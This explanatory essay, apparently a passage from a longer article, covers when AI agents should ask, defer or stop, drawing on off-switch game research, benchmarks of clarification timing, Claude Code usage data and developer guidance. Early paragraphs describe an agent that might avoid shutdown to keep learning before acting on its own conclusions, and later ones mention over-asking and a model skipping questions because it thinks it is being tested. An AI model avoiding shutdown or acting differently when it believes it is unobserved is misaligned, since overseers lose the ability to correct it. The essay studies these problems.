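If the assistant always asks without describing the program, the user should approve only on the new system, and the average payoff is 1. The payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-system programs without asking and asks only about new-system ones. If the assistant could tell the user which program it had, always asking would give 2. So the usefulness of asking depends partly on what the agent includes in its request. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human somewhat more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the best policy defer less.

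Another difficulty is that the original game lasts only one round. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that in a longer game, an agent that lets itself be switched off gives up later chances to learn and act. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* adds that an agent that defers only because it is uncertain might prefer to avoid shutdown, study people until it has learned all it can about their preferences, and then act on its conclusions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem, since the human's decision is the only source of information in their game.

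This would do no harm if the agent were sure to reach the right conclusions. But according to Arbital, nobody knows how to specify the agent's initial uncertainty so that it would, and the off switch is supposed to protect people from that kind of specification mistake. Designers can't solve this by making the agent extremely uncertain, because an agent with more doubt than the evidence warrants becomes less useful, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found.

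*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving an agent separate objectives for deferring to humans, keeping its off switch accessible, telling the truth and limiting side effects. These all rank above the task, so no task reward is large enough to outweigh them. The paper proves that the chance of a violation stays bounded even if the agent has learned each objective slightly wrong. Under this design, deference doesn't depend on the agent being unsure what people want, but developers still have to teach it what counts as deferring.

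### What one threshold leaves out

The simplest rule covers a single action and treats every error as equally harmful. A real task has many steps, and errors do far more harm at some steps than at others. Suppose asking takes five minutes of someone's time. If a bad draft of an email takes six minutes to fix, the agent should write the draft without asking unless its chance of getting it right is below 17 percent. If sending a wrong email to every customer would cause 50 hours of work, the agent should ask first unless it is more than 99.8 percent sure the email is right. An agent whose confidence is between these two thresholds should therefore write the draft without asking, but ask before sending it.

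Agents also have options between acting and escalating, such as retrieving more information, verifying, retrying and revising (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*). The paper gives the example of an assistant that answers questions about purchasing rules. If it finds too few relevant rules, it searches again. It then drafts an answer, which a separate program checks. A human reviews the draft only if the check raises doubts.

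Such a check can be well worth running. Suppose an agent is 70 percent sure it is right, and an error is four times as bad as asking a human. If asking counts as a loss of 1, acting has an expected loss of 1.2. Now suppose the check adds a loss of 0.1, catches 80 percent of errors and never raises a false alarm. If the agent asks only when the check finds an error, its expected loss is 0.1 for the check, 0.24 for asking and 0.24 for the errors the check misses, or 0.58 in total.

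An agent can also involve a human without handing over the whole task. If it is processing 100 invoices, it can finish the 94 it understands and pass on the other six, or it can ask a single question and keep the task. Suppose an error wastes 20 minutes and a human takes ten minutes to take over the task. The agent should then hand over only when its chance of being right is below 50 percent. If answering one question takes the human 30 seconds and resolves the uncertainty, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 97.5 percent sure. In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe how research has progressed from agents that abstain, to agents that diagnose why they are unsure, to agents that learn which questions to ask. They describe fixed thresholds as simple but brittle, and say that learned policies take more resources to train.

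Finally, whether a request is worth making depends on how many others the human receives. If agents make 1,000 decisions a day and escalate 30 percent of them, at three minutes each, they create 15 hours of work. A reviewer with that workload may start approving requests without reading them, much as pilots switched off warning systems that went off too often. If the reviewer's accuracy falls from 100 to 80 percent, the confidence threshold for acting without asking, at a cost ratio of four, falls from 75 to 55 percent, and many of the requests are no longer worth making.

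An agent that weighs each request separately doesn't account for the reviewer's limited time. If the reviewer can make only 50 careful decisions a day, the agents should send the 50 where a human is likely to prevent the most harm. The right threshold for sending a decision then rises and falls with the reviewer's workload, even if the agents' accuracy and the harm their errors cause stay the same.

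## AI agents: how early in a task to ask, pause or stop

Even when a question is worth a human's time, an agent still has to decide when to ask it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. One question at the start would have saved that work. But an agent that asks everything at the start will also ask about things it would have found out for itself later, perhaps from the previous quarter's report.

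*LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with part of the instructions missing, lists three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the user, delays the work, and, if the agent asks too much, reduces the user's confidence in it. According to Gulati and colleagues, the HiL-Bench benchmark penalizes both needless questions and failures to escalate, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. Similarly, Luo and colleagues' scenes without a pedestrian exposed the driving model that braked indiscriminately.

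### Supplying the answer early or late

Gulati and colleagues varied when the agent gets its answer, which neither benchmark does. They used 84 tasks from *LHAW*, drawn from MCP-Atlas (short tasks with software tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software). Each task lacked at least one of four kinds of information: the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule to follow) or context.

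The agents could not ask questions. Instead, a message worded as the user's afterthought supplied the missing information partway through. It arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. For comparison, the researchers also ran each task with complete instructions from the start, and with the information missing throughout. There were 6,048 runs in total, with up to four models per task and three attempts per condition. The table gives the share of cases, each pairing one task with one model, in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

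| Tasks and missing information | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
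| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, clarifying the goal 10 percent of the way through a task nearly doubled the success rate, from 0.40 to 0.78. Most of that gain was gone if the clarification came at 30 percent, and all of it was gone by 70 percent. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10 percent point comes after the first or second action. For short tasks, the best time to ask about the goal is therefore at or near the start.

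Gulati and colleagues conclude that input details keep their value for longer, until about halfway through a task. The MCP-Atlas results give this little support. Providing the input details at the start raised success by 24 points, but providing them 30 or 50 percent of the way through recovered only three of those points, or about one case in 28. Clarifying the goal at 30 percent recovered ten of 40 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, input details did keep most of their value until halfway, but so did goals, which were still worth 35 points at 70 percent. The type of task seems to matter at least as much as the type of information.

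In nine of the 11 combinations of task set and information type, no later message did better than the one at 10 percent, although the paper presents its findings as a challenge to the intuition that earlier is always better. Later messages also wasted more work. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from 0.7 to 10.4 as the message moved from 10 to 90 percent. The researchers treat this count as an upper limit on waste, because some of the extra actions, such as looking through a database, taught the agent something useful.

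### Why answers lose value

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a model of commitment. As an agent works, more of what it has done depends on its guess about the missing detail. If C(t) is the committed share at time t, then

value of the answer at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

If an answer at the start would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points, the same answer can add at most ten once three quarters of the work is committed to a guess. The researchers expected commitment to a goal to build up quickly, because nearly every action depends on the goal. An input affects only the steps that use it, so commitment should grow more evenly. A constraint may go unnoticed until the agent has broken it.

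The formal definition of C(t) is a little odd. It is the fraction of the actions taken so far that depend on the missing detail, so if that detail is the goal and the first action depends on it, C is already 1 and the answer is worthless. The model makes more sense if C is a share of the work in the whole task.

It also assumes that agents can't undo committed work, which isn't always true. In one MCP-Atlas task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet but didn't name a format, and the models chose JSON, a format meant for programs. When the message asking for CSV, a spreadsheet format, came halfway through the task, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came 90 percent of the way through, all three had finished in the wrong format. But converting a finished file is a small job, so part of the measured loss may reflect how these models handled late corrections.

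### Is a late answer worse than none?

The paper's detailed results don't support its abstract's claim that putting off any type of clarification past the midpoint makes performance worse than "never asking at all". Of the 22 success rates for messages at 70 and 90 percent of the way through a task, twelve are higher than the rate without the information, four are equal and six are lower. All eight from SWE-Bench Pro are higher.

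Most of the six shortfalls are also tiny, and three are only one percentage point. The largest is 20 points, but that is one extra failure in five cases. The most suggestive is for input details on MCP-Atlas, where the success rate was 0.25 with a message 90 percent of the way through the task and 0.33 with no message, a difference of about two cases.

A late answer can still do harm. In one budget task, agents learned halfway through that all figures should be in thousands. Some then rescaled the tables they had already made and introduced rounding errors, which lowered their partial scores. The errors didn't affect the success rate, because agents failed every TheAgentCompany task used to test missing constraints, even when they had the constraint from the start.

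### When models choose to ask

In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each model 100 times on TheAgentCompany tasks.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | none |

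The prompt warned the models that the task might be missing critical information and told them to use the tool to ask for it, although the researchers call these sessions unscripted. The models would probably have asked even less without that prompt, which makes Gemini's silence more striking. "Over-clarifier" is also a strange label for GPT-5.2, because the prompt told it to ask and every task was missing something, although agents could complete some tasks anyway.

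Gulati and colleagues also conclude that none of the models asked within the best window, which for questions about goals ends soon after 10 percent of the task. But that window is based largely on results from MCP-Atlas. The models were asking on TheAgentCompany, where clarifying the goal made no reliable difference at any point, so there is little evidence that asking at 43 percent was too late.

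Models that asked more often didn't succeed more often. Claude succeeded in 11 percent of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3 percent, although GPT-5.2 asked more specific questions. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the questions did harm. All three models now have successors, and the original three behaved so differently that their figures are a poor guide to how a newer model would behave.

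### How often Claude Code stops

Data from everyday use show how an agent behaves when nobody has deliberately removed part of its instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. According to a blog post from the software company Cosmic, Claude asked questions in 16.4 percent of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1 percent.

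| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories. Only about one stop in nine was to get approval for an action. The most common reason was to let the user choose between plans, a decision that naturally comes near the start of a task.

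Anthropic takes the increase on harder tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing anything, may affect the figures.

Harder tasks also take more actions, which could produce the same pattern by itself. An agent that stopped at random before one action in a hundred would stop in about 5 percent of turns with five actions and 11 percent of turns with 12 actions. To find out whether Claude stops at the right moments, researchers would have to check whether it was more likely to go wrong where it asked than where it carried on.

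Users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They have moved from checking actions beforehand to stepping in afterwards, which works well for actions they can undo.

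Most actions seem to be reversible. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person who approved only those actions would have few to review, provided the agent could recognize them.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says Claude should ideally "raise concerns before undertaking a task rather than abandoning it midway", because incomplete actions can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. It compares this to a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have doubts about instead of stopping partway through. It also warns against asking too many questions during simple tasks, and against actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request.

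This advice is hardest to follow when the concern first arises midway through the task. If Claude then thinks it should depart from its instructions, under the constitution it should prefer the most cautious action available, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, but at that point the most cautious action may be to finish.

OpenAI's guidance puts more emphasis on limiting side effects. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling what else their actions change. On 29 October, OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company revised it because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

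Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new and old versions. Under the spec, a model should seek clarification as needed and check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection. It should support attempts to correct it or shut it down. It must "treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this rule, a model that wrongly concluded it was in a test might skip a question it would otherwise have asked.

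Mowshowitz reports that the new version also lets users explicitly override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects. He regrets the change, though when he consulted an AI model, its answer was that the change made no practical difference.

### A database migration, step by step

Suppose a company asks an agent to move two million customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent could ask about every doubt or run the whole migration without asking. It also has several graded options in between, most of which reduce the harm a mistake could do without slowing the agent down.

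The agent can begin with permission to read the old database but not to change it. It can then count the records, look for damaged ones and find out which programs use them, which answers many questions without involving anyone. Reading is unlikely to reveal whether the company wants to keep the records of customers who have closed their accounts. The agent should ask this at the start because it concerns the goal.

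Next, the agent can rehearse the migration on a copy of the database to see how long it takes and which records cause errors. Someone has to tell the agent explicitly that the database is a copy, because OpenAI's rule otherwise requires it to treat every change as real. Mistaking the real database for the copy would be much worse than the opposite mistake.

For the real migration, the company can set the agent's permissions so that it can add records to the new database but not delete any from the old one. Unlike a confidence threshold, this limit still works when the agent is overconfident. The agent then copies the records in batches of 50,000 and compares the two databases after each batch. If an error affects every record, the first comparison will reveal it after one fortieth of the work. The old database stays in use until the copying is complete, and the company keeps it for a month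 after the website switches over.

As with the email to customers in the previous section, a mistake does more harm at the later steps. If answering takes someone five minutes, the same rule gives these thresholds:

| Next step | Time lost if it is a mistake | Doubt that justifies asking first |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearse on a copy | 20 minutes | 25% |
| Copy the real records | 1 hour | 8% |
| Switch the website to the new database | 4 hours | 2% |
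| Delete the old database | 200 hours | 0.04% |

An agent with a 5 percent doubt should therefore rehearse and copy without asking, but ask before it switches the website.

Waiting is even better if the work may answer the question. Suppose the rehearsal will answer it half the time, but a wrong guess would waste all 20 minutes of the rehearsal. Asking first takes five minutes. Rehearsing first takes an average of 2.5 minutes of questions, plus 20 minutes multiplied by the probability of a wrong guess, so it is better when that probability is below 12.5 percent. This counts a minute of the agent's time as equal to a minute of a person's. If the agent's time is less valuable, the agent should rehearse first even when a wrong guess is considerably more likely.

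On the other hand, a user who has just typed the instructions is probably still at the keyboard, but may be asleep by the time the rehearsal ends. The agent can partly avoid this problem by asking about the closed accounts without stopping, and copying the open ones while it waits for an answer.

Some products offer settings between full supervision and none. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* describes a plan mode in which the agent behaves much like a chatbot, permission requests before it runs commands or edits files, and an automatic mode in which it takes many steps without approval. These settings mostly control which kinds of action need approval, so a user who wants the agent to be more careful with the real database than with the copy has to arrange that separately.

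### The first irreversible action

An agent's nearest equivalent to a car's last safe moment is just before its first irreversible action. Until then, a mistake only wastes work. In the migration, that action appears to be deleting the old database, but it may come sooner. Once customers have placed orders through the new database, going back to the old one means losing those orders or copying them across, so the switch becomes harder to reverse the longer the agent waits.

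An agent can usually stop just before a deletion and wait overnight for an answer, whereas a moving car keeps getting closer to the point where it must act. An agent's sudden stop also doesn't jolt passengers or risk a collision from behind. The case for carrying on normally and then stopping completely at the risky step is therefore stronger for agents than for cars. The exceptions are tasks where the situation keeps changing while the agent waits, such as trading shares or repairing a website that is already down.

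The agent must also recognize the boundary, which can be harder than calculating a stopping distance. Deleting a database should be treated as irreversible unless someone has checked that its backup works. Adding records can also have irreversible effects. If the new database automatically sends a welcome email to each new customer, the agent will have sent 50,000 emails by the first checkpoint. A rehearsal on a copy of the database could reveal this if the copy has the same automatic emails and sends them to a test address.

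The most serious flaw in the comparison concerns what happens when the system stops. A stationary car is usually safe, though not if it stops halfway through a merge. An agent that stops halfway through switching the website's database may leave some orders going to one database and some to the other.

Suppose an agent is switching a website to a new database, which takes an hour, and the website works badly during the switch. Forty minutes in, the agent finds evidence of a 10 percent chance that the new database is faulty. Finishing would take 20 minutes, plus four hours of repairs if the database is faulty, for an average of 44 minutes. Asking would take five minutes of someone's time and leave the website half switched for 30 minutes while the agent waits. The agent would then need 20 minutes to finish or, if the database is faulty, 40 minutes to undo the switch. Asking would therefore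 take 57 minutes on average, so the agent should finish without asking.

Once the switch is under way, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above about 16 percent. Before the switch began, when waiting did no harm, the threshold was 2 percent. A cautious agent that kept using the 2 percent threshold would stop during the switch, when stopping does the most harm.

Engineers can design some tasks so that stopping partway is safe. Databases let a program group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so if the agent stops partway through one, the records stay as they were. When a job is too big for a single transaction, the agent can divide it into stages that each leave the website working, and pause only between them. People also need to know where these stopping points are. According to the AI Agent Index, users can pause or stop Claude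 Code at any time, but doing so during the switch may cause the damage they were trying to prevent.
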